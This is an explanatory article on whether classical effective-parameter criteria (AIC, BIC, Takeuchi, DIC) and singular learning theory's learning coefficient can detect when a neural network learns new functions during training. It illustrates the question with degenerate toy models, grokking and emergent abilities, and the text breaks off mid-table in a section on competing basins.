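# Can effective complexity measures track when a neural network learns new functions?

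## What would it mean for a complexity measure to track learning?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It uses them to turn an input, such as a sentence, an image or a row of figures, into an output through multiplication, addition and other operations. Training is the search for good parameter values. The developer chooses a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs on the training examples are far from the desired ones and low when they are close. An algorithm, usually a variant of gradient descent, then repeatedly adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run is the whole sequence of these steps, and a checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point in the run.

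A neural network's parameter count stays the same throughout training because it depends on the network's design, which the developer chooses beforehand. Training changes only the parameters' values, and the function that the network computes changes with them. A language model's first checkpoint produces near-random text and its last may translate or write code, yet both have the same number of parameters.

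Researchers who want a number that changes during training use effective complexity, which is roughly how many parameters the current solution actually uses. Classical statistics has several ways to estimate it. A newer estimate, the learning coefficient, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings can give the same function. Computing any of these measures at each checkpoint and plotting the results over the training run gives a complexity curve. Researchers hope the curve will move when the network learns something new, even if nobody wrote a test for it.

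The loss alone is a poor guide to when a network learns a new function, because it averages over many skills. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, point out that this average can hide abrupt changes in single capabilities. They raise this as a safety concern, because if a capability can appear after a little more training, tests on intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model. For example, in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Their statistics on its vocabulary showed a distinct shift from fragments to whole words, which the loss curves did not show. But they had to know to count words, and a complexity measure would be most useful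 where researchers don't know what to look for.

### Two parameters that do the work of one

The simplest model with this kind of slack is

y = abx + noise,

where x is the input, y is the output, and a and b are the parameters. The model multiplies x by a and then by b, so only the product ab affects the output. The settings a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6 both give the function 6x, and so does a = −2, b = −3. In the plane of all possible pairs (a, b), the settings that give 6x form a curve with two branches, and the model can sit anywhere on it. It has two parameters, but the data can pin down only one number.

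This freedom is called degeneracy, meaning that parameters can change near a solution with little or no change in the loss. *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Fréchet Averages* (da Silva, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-parameter model to show how degeneracy causes problems for methods that treat parameters as if they were the function, such as averaging two copies of a network. The copies (2, 3) and (−2, −3) compute the same function, but their average is (0, 0), which outputs zero for every input.

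They also work out the model's Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in the parameters. Up to a factor that depends on the inputs and the noise, it is

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | b² | ab |
| **b** | ab | a² |

The determinant is a²b² − (ab)² = 0 for all parameter values, so the matrix has no inverse, and a small step in some direction leaves the predictions unchanged. However, the entries depend on the parameter values. The diagonal entries are 9 and 4 at (2, 3), and 36 and 1 at (1, 6). The function is the same at both points, but a measure that summed the diagonal would rise from 13 to 37.

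Real networks have the same slack in more forms. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, compare logistic regression, a standard statistical model, with a tiny network that has one hidden neuron. In logistic regression with a single input, α and β set the position and steepness of an S-shaped curve, and different values give different curves. The network adds γ, which shifts the curve up or down, and δ, which stretches it. When δ is zero, the S-curve drops out of the formula, and α and β can take any values without affecting the output. In larger networks, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the output unchanged. Da Silva and colleagues note that transformers, the design behind current language models, have continuous families of parameter settings in their attention layers that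 give the same output.

The next two sections apply the classical parameter counts, then the learning coefficient, to y = abx. Most of the difficulty arises at ab = 0, where the equivalent settings of a and b form two crossing lines instead of a smooth curve.

### Function, mechanism and geometry

A network's function, its mechanism and the geometry of its loss can all change between checkpoints. The function is the network's input-output behaviour, meaning which answer it gives to each question. The mechanism is the internal computation that produces the answer, including what each component does. The geometry is the shape of the loss around the current parameters, including how many directions are steep, how many are flat, and how flat they are. The complexity measures considered here measure geometry, so using one to detect a new function assumes that geometry and function change together,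 but one can change without the other.

In the two-parameter model, the geometry can change on its own. Suppose the model has reached (1, 6) and training continues with weight decay, a common penalty on large parameter values. The penalty moves the model along its curve towards a = b ≈ 2.45, with almost no change in the product. The mechanism is still two multiplications and the function is still very nearly 6x, but the curvature of the loss is quite different at the model's new position.

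The function can also change while the complexity measure stays the same. Suppose we retrain the model on data with a slope of −6, so that it moves from (2, 3) to (−2, 3). Every output changes sign, but the loss around the new solution is an exact mirror image of the loss around the old one, so any measure that depends only on the shape of the loss has the same value at both. Even a perfectly estimated complexity measure will be the same before and after a network replaces one function with another that is equally complex, though it may change during the transition.

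Barez and colleagues report work in which the components that carry out an algorithm change during training while the algorithm persists. In the most trivial case, two neurons swap positions, which changes neither the outputs nor the shape of the loss. A more interesting case is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. During the long plateau in between, accuracy on unseen examples barely changes, but the circuit that will eventually produce the right answers is already growing inside the network.

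Evidence about one of the three is therefore not evidence about the other two, so a good experiment records them separately. For example, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) divides training into stages using only turning points in a complexity curve, then checks each stage against changes in internal structure and behaviour. Most stages match such a change, which is encouraging, but some have no known counterpart.

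### When has a network learned something new?

Strictly speaking, almost every training step produces a new function, since almost every step changes some output by some tiny amount. A useful definition has to be coarser. Here a network has learned a new function when it can do a specified task at a later checkpoint that it could not do at an earlier one, on inputs that were not in its training data, and by a margin that chance does not explain. The requirement of unseen inputs separates a rule from a memorised list of answers. (Memorising is a change in the function too, and a complexity measure may well respond to it, so experiments need to score both.)

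The definition leaves open what "can do" means, and when a network appears to learn a task depends heavily on that choice. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this point about models of increasing size, and the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints. Suppose a task requires ten digits in a row, and the network gets each one right with probability p. If errors are roughly independent, the chance of a perfect answer is about p¹⁰.

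| Chance that one digit is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Both columns describe the same outputs. When we count perfect answers, the network seems unable to do the task until p is well above 70%, and then improves quickly. When we count wrong digits, it improves steadily from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two pass/fail scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade.

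Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, solved a case of this within a single training run. Their network is purely linear, and it learns to copy another linear network from examples. An answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε. The loss on unseen data falls smoothly, while accuracy follows the formula

accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L)),

where L is the loss and erf is a standard S-shaped function. When the loss is a hundred times the threshold, accuracy is about 8%; when it is a quarter of the threshold, accuracy is about 95%. The loss on the training data passes through that range earlier, so the accuracy curves look like textbook grokking, with a long delay and then a jump. Nothing in the network changes abruptly at that moment. A stricter threshold would simply move the jump to a later step. Levi and colleagues call the jump an artefact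 of the definition of accuracy, although they note that accuracy is not an explicit function of the loss in more general settings, so the result does not explain away every case of grokking.

Sharp changes in performance can remain even when the score is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored language model checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). Performance still rose sharply once the training loss fell below a certain level, as it did under accuracy. Even then, the sharp change may be the sum of many gradual changes inside the network. Barez and colleagues regard it as an open question which sharp changes in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism.

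To date a change, Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, fit the same S-shaped function to training and validation accuracy, then record the time of each curve's midpoint and the steepness there. They acknowledge that the time depends on choosing the midpoint as the threshold. The steepness shows how much that choice matters. If accuracy rises within a hundred steps, any reasonable threshold gives nearly the same date, but a rise over fifty thousand steps has no precise date, so it makes little sense to ask whether a complexity curve moved just before it.

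### Four tests

The following sections cover the same four questions for every measure: whether it changes when the network's behaviour changes, whether it stays constant when behaviour does, whether it changes before or after behaviour does, and whether the result replicates.

A hit is a movement in the complexity curve that accompanies a change in behaviour. To count hits fairly, a researcher has to use behavioural scores, preferably continuous ones, to decide what changed and when, without looking at the complexity curve. Some misses are unavoidable, as the mirror-image example above shows.

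False alarms need as much attention as missed transitions and are easier to overlook. A measure that rises throughout training will rise when the network learns a new function, but also when it learns nothing new. To detect this, a study needs to examine stretches of training, or whole runs, in which nothing new was learned, as well as the periods around known transitions. A measure can also move because the network's mechanism has changed while its behaviour has not. That may be a valuable discovery about the network, but it is still a false alarm for someone who wants to know about new functions.

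A complexity measure that changes before the network's behaviour does could serve as a warning, whereas one that changes afterwards can only confirm what ordinary tests have already shown. But a pass/fail score can make a measure seem to change early. In the linear network studied by Levi and colleagues, the falling loss predicts the jump in accuracy only because the accuracy score registers so little of the improvement until late. Even when a measure really does change first, it is much easier to discover this afterwards than to use it for prediction. Barez and colleagues describe nearly all the evidence that internal changes come before behavioural ones as retrospective, because researchers study the finished network, work out what to look for, and then go back through the saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues apply the same caution to the learning coefficient.

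Repeating training runs matters because the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples, can determine whether a skill appears at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of a language model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset the last layers of each, and trained each one further on text that was 10% exam questions. The copies split into two groups. One scored near zero on the MMLU exam because it never recovered the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The split remained when they scored the copies by loss instead of accuracy. A single run can therefore show a sudden success or a flat failure that isn't typical of the whole set.

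That variation also provides a good control. If some seeds acquire a skill and others, with the same design and data, do not, a measure that tracks the skill should move in the first group and stay flat in the second. Some measures also need to be repeated with different estimation settings. The learning coefficient of a large network is too hard to calculate exactly, so researchers estimate it with a sampler, which randomly explores the parameters near a checkpoint. The sampler has its own settings, such as its step size and how far it can move from the checkpoint. If a bump in the curve disappears when those settings change within a reasonable range, it is evidence about the sampler rather than the network.

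## How do classical criteria count effective parameters, and where does the count break?

Statisticians developed the classical criteria to choose between models of different sizes. A fifth-degree polynomial always fits ten data points at least as closely as a straight line, so they needed a way to decide whether the closer fit justifies four extra parameters. Each criterion adds a penalty for complexity to the loss after fitting. That penalty is an estimate of effective complexity, but in the two best-known criteria it cannot change from one checkpoint to the next.

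### AIC and BIC

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are

AIC = −2 log L + 2k

BIC = −2 log L + k log n,

where L is the likelihood of the data at the best-fitting parameters, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of data points. For most classifiers and language models, −log L is just the training loss summed over all the examples. The factor of 2 is a convention. Without it, the penalties are k and (k/2) log n.

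AIC estimates the expected loss on new data. *On Model Selection in Cosmology* (Kerscher and Weller, 2019) explains that the training loss is too low an estimate because the same data are used both to choose the parameters and to evaluate them. Akaike showed that, with enough data, the training loss of a model with k parameters fitted to n data points is too low by an average of k/n per data point, or k in total.

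The simplest case is estimating the mean of n numbers with variance 1, using half the squared error as the loss. The expected total loss at the true mean is n/2. The sample average fits its own sample slightly better, so its expected training loss is (n − 1)/2. Its expected loss on n new numbers is (n + 1)/2, because it differs slightly from the true mean. The gap between the training loss and the loss on new data is 1, half from fitting noise in the sample and half from the resulting error on new data. Each parameter adds the same gap if there is plenty of data and the model is regular, meaning that different parameter settings give different distributions and the Fisher matrix has an inverse. A model that is not regular is called singular, and neural networks are generally singular.

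BIC approximates the free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the evidence. The evidence is the probability of the data averaged over all the parameter values that the model allowed beforehand, weighted by a prior. MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, writes it as the best-fit likelihood multiplied by an "Occam factor". For one parameter, this factor is the width of the range that remains plausible after seeing the data, divided by the width of the range that was plausible before. The remaining range narrows in proportion to 1/√n, so each parameter adds ½ log n to the free energy. For k parameters, MacKay approximates the peak of the posterior by a Gaussian and gets

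Occam factor ≈ P(w) (2π)^(k/2) det(A)^(−1/2),

where P(w) is the prior density at the best parameters and A is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the negative log posterior. The entries of A grow roughly in proportion to n, so its determinant grows as n^k. Taking the negative logarithm gives (k/2) log n plus terms that stop growing, which BIC drops.

Kerscher and Weller compare two models of the expansion of the universe on 580 supernovae. One model has an extra parameter that barely improves the fit, so the difference between the models' scores comes almost entirely from the penalty for that parameter. The difference is 2.0 in AIC and 6.3 in BIC, where the penalty per parameter is log 580.

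Within a single training run, the parameter count k and the sample size n are constant. An AIC or BIC curve is therefore the training loss curve, rescaled and shifted up by a fixed amount, so it adds no information beyond the loss itself. Both formulas also apply only to the best-fitting parameters, which a checkpoint from the middle of training has not reached.

### Penalties that can change during training

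Takeuchi's information criterion replaces k with

Tr(H⁻¹C),

where Tr is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), H is the Hessian of the average loss, and C measures how much the gradient varies from one example to another. With one parameter this is simply C/H, gradient noise divided by curvature. Noisy gradients move the minimum about from sample to sample, and strong curvature limits how far it moves. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, note that H and C are equal when the model can represent the true distribution, in which case the trace is the parameter count and the criterion reduces to AIC.

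*On the interplay between noise and curvature* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where the model is wrong. Suppose we estimate a mean with a model that assumes variance 1, but the data have variance 4. Then H = 1 and C = 4, so the penalty for this single parameter is 4. This is correct, because the gap between the loss on new data and the loss on the training data is four times as large as it would be if the variance were 1.

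A different approach, which MacKay and Moody brought to neural networks, counts directions in parameter space by how firmly the data determine them:

N = Σ hᵢ / (hᵢ + z).

Here the hᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the curvatures along its principal directions, and z is the strength of a regulariser such as weight decay. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, point out that an eigenvalue much larger than z adds about 1 to the sum and one much smaller adds about 0. The regulariser pulls each parameter towards zero while the data pull it towards its best-fitting value, and hᵢ / (hᵢ + z) is the fraction of the distance from zero to that value that the estimate covers. This follows from the definition in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), which computes the count from the matrix that turns unregularised estimates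 into regularised ones.

Take three parameters with eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01:

| Regulariser z | From 100 | From 1 | From 0.01 | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 2.91 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

With z = 1, the data almost entirely determine the first direction, the regulariser almost entirely determines the third, and the two contribute equally to the second. But the count depends on z, and the same solution can have nearly three effective parameters or about half of one. It also depends on the amount of data. If the loss is a sum over examples, a hundred times as much data multiplies every eigenvalue by 100 and raises the count in the middle row from 1.50 to 2.49. Maddox and colleagues report that trained networks typically have a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero, with a gap between them.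 If the gap is wide, any z well inside it gives nearly the same count.

In *The Effective Number of Parameters*, Moody tested the formula on a small nonlinear problem. He fitted a sum of three S-shaped curves to training sets of 50 points and estimated the effective number of parameters from the gap between training and test error. His full formula, which allows for the nonlinearity, agreed with this estimate within experimental error. The eigenvalue sum, which treats the model as locally linear, agreed only when weight decay was very large.

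A cruder count is the rank of the Hessian or the Fisher matrix, which is the number of non-zero eigenvalues and the limit of the sum as z goes to zero. In practice almost no computed eigenvalue is exactly zero, so the count requires a cutoff. Thomas and colleagues discard eigenvalues below a fixed fraction of the largest before they invert the Hessian. Lowering that fraction from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand raises the rank of the three-parameter example from two to three.

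The choice between the two matrices also matters partway through training, when the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues. With z = 1, an eigenvalue of −0.9 contributes −9 to the sum, which makes no sense as a count. The Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues. *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension* (2020) uses it differently, counting the small cubes needed to cover the whole parameter space when the Fisher matrix sets the distances. The cubes shrink as the amount of data grows. In simple networks, the resulting dimension was well below the parameter count even for large n. However, it describes all the parameter values a model can take, so it stays the same throughout training, as k does.

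The deviance information criterion (DIC) gets its count by averaging over plausible parameter values. Write D for −2 log L. The effective number of parameters is

p = (average of D over the posterior) − (D at the posterior's average parameters),

and DIC is D at the average parameters plus 2p. When the posterior is Gaussian, p equals the eigenvalue sum. Kerscher and Weller describe DIC as a popular revision of AIC that has also attracted criticism.

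### The count for y = abx

These counts fail for the two-parameter model y = abx + noise. With the constant factor set to 1, its Fisher matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), which makes it the outer product of (b, a) with itself. One eigenvalue is a² + b², in the direction (b, a), which changes ab fastest. The other is 0, in the direction (a, −b), which runs along the curve of settings with the same ab. The rank is therefore one everywhere except at the origin, where the matrix is zero and has rank zero.

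| (a, b) | Slope ab | Eigenvalues | Rank | Eigenvalue sum, z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 6) | 6 | 37 and 0 | 1 | 0.97 |
| (2.45, 2.45) | 6 | 12 and 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.02 and 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

The derivation of BIC fails at the Gaussian approximation, which requires the posterior to narrow in all k directions as data accumulate. Along the curve, the data never narrow it. Without a prior, det(A) is zero and the Occam factor is infinite. A prior adds curvature along the curve, but that curvature doesn't grow with n, so the determinant grows as n instead of n². The correct penalty at a slope of 6 is therefore ½ log n, half of what BIC gives for two parameters.

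MacKay noted that when several relabelled parameter settings are equivalent, the evidence has to be multiplied by their number. This corrects for one form of degeneracy, such as the pair (2, 3) and (−2, −3), which adds only a factor of 2, but it doesn't work for a continuous curve of equivalent settings.

Away from the origin, we can correct the count by using the rank in place of k. This fails at the origin, where the rank is zero and the free energy would therefore have no penalty growing with n. The data do constrain the parameters, since a = b = 1 gives a slope of 1, which enough data will rule out if the true slope is zero. As we move away from the origin along a = b = t, the loss rises in proportion to t⁴, but the quadratic approximation misses this rise because the second derivative of t⁴ is zero at t = 0. The learning coefficient, explained in the next section, comes from measuring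 the low-loss region without that approximation.

The derivation of Takeuchi's criterion fails before it reaches the step that needs the missing inverse H⁻¹. It assumes that there is one best parameter setting and that the settings fitted to different samples follow a Gaussian distribution around it. In the model y = abx, every pair (a, b) whose product equals the best slope fits equally well, and the starting point and details of training determine which pair the model reaches.

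Naganuma and colleagues describe a common workaround, damping, which adds a small constant z to every eigenvalue of H before inverting. If H = C, the damped trace equals the eigenvalue sum, so it gives the values in the last column of the table and has the same weaknesses. Weight decay would move the parameters from (1, 6) to (2.45, 2.45), which changes the count although the function stays the same. With z = 10, the count drops from 0.79 to 0.55, a clear false alarm. Maddox and colleagues recognise that the Hessian depends on how the model is parameterised, and compare only models with the same parameterisation. That precaution doesn't help here, because both points belong to the same model.

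Another workaround keeps only the diagonal entries of the matrices, since inverting a full matrix takes far too much computation for a large network. For y = abx with H = C, the diagonal version gives b²/b² + a²/a² = 2 wherever neither parameter is zero. The information about the degeneracy was all in the off-diagonal entries, so without them the criterion goes back to counting parameters. Tr(C)/Tr(H), an approximation that needs even less computation, gives 1 here, but it would give 1 for a model of any size whenever H = C. Both approximations can still register changes in gradient noise relative to curvature, which may be useful, but they are poor at counting degenerate directions.

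DIC can give this model a negative effective number of parameters. If the prior assigns equal density to (a, b) and (−a, −b), the posterior has two symmetric branches and its mean is (0, 0), which gives a slope of zero. With 100 data points at x = 1 or −1, a fitted slope of 6 and noise of variance 1, the effective number of parameters is about −3,600.

### The right AIC penalty at singularities and boundaries

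The model y = abx is an easy case for predictive loss. Least squares can fit any slope ab, and only the slope affects the predictions, so the right AIC penalty is 1 even when the true slope is zero. The parameters are redundant, but the set of functions is an ordinary line. In other models, the set of distributions itself has edges or corners, and the right penalty can be below or above the parameter count.

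The simplest example in *A generalized AIC for models with singularities and boundaries* (Mitchell, Allman and Rhodes, 2022) is a coin that may favour heads but not tails. The model has one parameter, the probability of heads, which must be at least ½. If the coin is actually fair, about half of all samples contain more tails than heads. In those samples the best-fitting probability is ½, the lowest value allowed, as if the model had no parameters to fit. In the rest, it equals the observed share of heads, as if the model had one ordinary parameter. The effective number of parameters is therefore ½.

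The same paper also studies models of evolutionary trees whose possible distributions lie on several half-lines meeting at a point. Each has one continuous parameter, the distance from that point. When the truth is at the meeting point and the half-lines are evenly spaced in a plane, Mitchell and colleagues' formulas give these counts:

| Half-lines | Effective parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
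| 2 (a straight line) | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.41 |
| 4 (a cross) | 1.64 |
| Very many | close to 2 |

The count rises because fitting can select the half-line closest to the noise. With very many half-lines, the fit can get near any point of the plane, so the model is as flexible as one with two parameters.

These corrections get smaller as the true parameter gets farther from the special point, measured in standard deviations of the sample mean. For the single half-line, ordinary AIC is accurate beyond about two standard deviations. More data shrinks this standard deviation, so the same true parameter can be effectively at the boundary in a small sample and far from it in a large one.

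The errors can be much larger. LaMont and Wiggins (2015), in *Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes*, consider a list of measurements in which at most one, unknown, has a non-zero mean. AIC counts one continuous parameter. If all the true means are zero, the fit selects the measurement with the largest noise, and the right penalty is the expected square of that noise, which is more than 7 for a hundred measurements. In another example, AIC's count is too high. Ten means must lie on the surface of a cone, which has nine dimensions, but at the tip of a very narrow, needle-like cone the right penalty is close to 1.

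Either paper's corrections would be hard to apply to a neural network. Mitchell and colleagues derive theirs from the known shape of the set of distributions, and nobody knows that shape around a typical checkpoint. LaMont and Wiggins treat the fitted model as the truth and calculate how much the fit would vary across new datasets drawn from it. For most networks, that would mean simulating many datasets for every checkpoint and retraining on each one.

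### Where the classical measures work

The main advantage of the classical measures is that researchers can approximate them on ordinary hardware. An exact Takeuchi calculation for ResNet-8, a small image classifier, would need about 200 terabytes of memory according to Naganuma and colleagues, but they used diagonal approximations on networks with up to 134 million parameters. *Cockpit* (2021), a debugging tool for neural network training, can display the exact Hessian trace during a run, along with versions of Takeuchi's criterion that need less computation. Statisticians have also studied the assumptions behind these measures for decades, so researchers can usually explain why one has failed.

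These counts can also track test loss in trained networks. Maddox and colleagues trained image classifiers of different widths and found the familiar pattern: as the network gets wider, test loss falls, rises and then falls again. Among networks wide enough to fit the training data almost perfectly, the eigenvalue sum followed the test loss, while the parameter count kept rising. Many of the extra parameters evidently added flat directions, which a curvature-based count correctly excludes.

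Thomas and colleagues found that, in small networks, Takeuchi's criterion matched the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training loss, more closely than AIC did. Across several architectures and datasets, it also did much better than the trace of the Hessian, which leaves out gradient noise. But their calculation used test data, and anyone who has test data can measure the gap directly. A network can also learn a new function without changing the gap, if the function lowers training and test loss equally.

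Results over a wider range of conditions are less encouraging. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked measures including AIC, Takeuchi's criterion and WAIC, a relative of AIC designed for singular models, on image classifiers tested with clean and corrupted pictures. How useful the measures were depended on the setting, and no family of measures was reliable in every setting.

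Naganuma and colleagues offer an explanation for some of this unevenness. They trained more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures and found that Takeuchi's criterion correlated well with the generalisation gap in settings close to the neural tangent kernel regime. Networks in this regime are so wide that their parameters barely move during training, and they behave almost like linear models in those parameters. The loss around the solution is then approximately quadratic, as the classical derivations require. Among small nonlinear networks outside the regime, a two-layer design showed no correlation, and a three-layer design showed a negative one even when they computed the criterion exactly. But the correlation was high in three-layer networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it to a later layer. They judged closeness to the regime mainly by the ratio of parameters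 to data points, which they acknowledge is only a rough guide.

A network near the kernel regime can learn new input-output behaviour, but it does so by reweighting features it had from the start. Outside that regime, the network builds new internal features as it trains, and Takeuchi's criterion loses its theoretical justification. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the criterion to detect new functions.

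## What does the learning coefficient measure that a parameter count misses?

To find the learning coefficient, written λ, take the lowest loss that a model can reach, averaged over unlimited data, and accept every parameter setting whose loss is at most ε higher. The accepted settings fill a region of volume V(ε), which shrinks as ε does. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain the law that this volume follows for small ε, which Sumio Watanabe, the founder of singular learning theory, discovered:

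V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out and the volume is proportional to ε^λ. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly as ε decreases. Lau and colleagues also describe this in terms of information: each time we halve ε, we need about λ more bits to specify the region.

### Volumes for two parameters

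The areas below are for two parameters that each lie between −1 and 1, so the whole square has an area of 4. Half the parameter count is 1 in every row.

| Excess loss | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² (w₂ unused) | 0.40 | 0.040 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 0.11 | 0.0035 | 3/4 | 1 |
| a²b² | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1/2 | 2 |

The first region is a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. With k parameters of this kind, the region is a ball whose volume is proportional to ε^(k/2), so λ is half the parameter count in a regular model.

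If the loss doesn't depend on w₂, the region is a strip of length 2 and width 2√ε. Its area is 4√ε, so λ = 1/2 and the unused parameter adds nothing to λ.

In the third row, w₁ can range over a width proportional to √ε and w₂ over a width proportional to ε^(1/4), so the area is proportional to ε^(3/4). The curvature along w₂ is zero at the minimum, so the rank of the Hessian doesn't count w₂. The data still constrain w₂, but more loosely than an ordinary parameter, so it adds 1/4 to λ instead of the usual 1/2.

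The last row is the model y = abx when the true slope is zero. The excess loss is a²b², up to a constant factor, and the region is a cross with arms along both axes. For a given a, b can range over a width of 2√ε/|a|, or the full width of the square if that is smaller. Adding up these widths gives an area of 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε). The power of ε gives λ = 1/2, and the extra logarithm gives a multiplicity of m = 2. When the true slope is 6, the region is a thin band around a smooth curve, with λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The rank falls from one to zero at the origin, but λ is the same in both cases and only the multiplicity changes.

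*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) gives a shortcut for finding λ and m when the excess loss is a product of powers of the parameters. The learning coefficient λ is the smallest reciprocal of an exponent, and m is the number of parameters that tie for it. For a²b², both reciprocals are 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For w₁²w₂⁴, they are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4. If we multiply ten parameters together instead of two and the true slope is still zero, half the parameter count rises to 5, but λ is still 1/2.

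Most losses aren't products, but a theorem of algebraic geometry, the resolution of singularities, guarantees that changes of variables can turn them into products. One of Watanabe's examples is a small neural network with three parameters and excess loss

(ab + c)² + a²b⁴.

We replace c with a new variable t, where c = ab(bt − 1). The loss becomes a²b⁴(1 + t²), and we can ignore the factor 1 + t² because it is never zero. The substitution also scales volumes by |a|b². For a and b, we add one to the variable's exponent in this volume factor and divide by its exponent in the loss. This gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for a and (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4 for b. Watanabe needs three more substitutions to cover the whole neighbourhood, but none gives a smaller number, so λ = 3/4. This is half of the 3/2 that the parameter count would give.

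### Steepness and simplicity

λ does not measure how wide a basin is, because the steepness of a quadratic direction changes only the constant c. If we multiply the w₁² term in the first row by 10,000, the disc becomes an ellipse with a hundredth of the area, πε/100. The area is still proportional to ε, so λ is still 1.

A nearly flat direction therefore adds as much to λ as a steep one. With excess loss w₁² + 0.000001w₂², λ is 1. Yet as long as ε is well above one millionth, the region is practically the strip from the second row, and its area shrinks as if λ were 1/2. The exact coefficient describes the limit as ε approaches zero, but any practical estimate measures the loss at some finite scale and may well return a number closer to 1/2. That number may be more useful to someone who wants to know how many parameters a network is really using.

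A low λ also doesn't mean that the function is simple. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single parameter w between 0 and 1,

f(x) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x),

where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0, where the model computes the random table, the squared error grows as w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. Near w = 1, where it computes the identity, λ = 1/2. By this measure the random table is the simpler of the two, because this model can produce it with less precise parameters. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, and think it possible that λ is closer to a function's intrinsic complexity in real networks, but they leave that for future work.

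### The free energy

In Bayesian learning, the volume of good parameters matters as well as the loss. The posterior gives each parameter setting a weight proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL), where L is the average loss on the n data points. Settings with an excess loss well above 1/n get almost no weight, so the total weight of a region is roughly e^(−nL), evaluated at its minimum, times the volume V(1/n). Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

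F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stop growing.

Watanabe proved this expansion for both singular and regular models, under technical conditions. In a regular model, λ = k/2 and m = 1, so the formula reduces to BIC. For y = abx with a true slope of zero and 20,000 data points, BIC's penalty is log n, or about 9.9. The correct penalty is ½ log n − log log n, or about 2.7, plus a constant. The multiplicity term, log log n, accounts for about 2.3 of the difference, so it isn't negligible at realistic sample sizes.

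Drton and Plummer (2013) checked the theory by simulation in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*. They used a mixture of two bell curves with three parameters, the two means and the mixing proportion. They generated samples of 50 to 100 points, computed the evidence and measured how fast it fell with log n. The rate corresponded to λ = 1.49 (1.5 in theory) when the data came from two separate bell curves, and to λ = 0.81 (0.75 in theory) when the data came from a single one. The model had the same three parameters both times, but its effective complexity was about twice as high when the data contained a second component. If something similar happens as a network learns structure in its data, a λ curve could show the change.

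### Two competing basins

Because the loss term grows as n and the complexity term only as log n, the posterior can move from one kind of solution to another as data accumulate. Suppose a model has two basins. The simple one has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and the complex one fits slightly better, with a loss of 0.49, but has λ = 30. Leaving out the smaller terms, their free energies are:

| Data points n | Simple basin: 0.50n + 10 log n | Complex basin: 0.49n + 30 log n |
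|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 697 |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,176 |
| 19,800 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| 30,000 | 15,103 | 15,009 |

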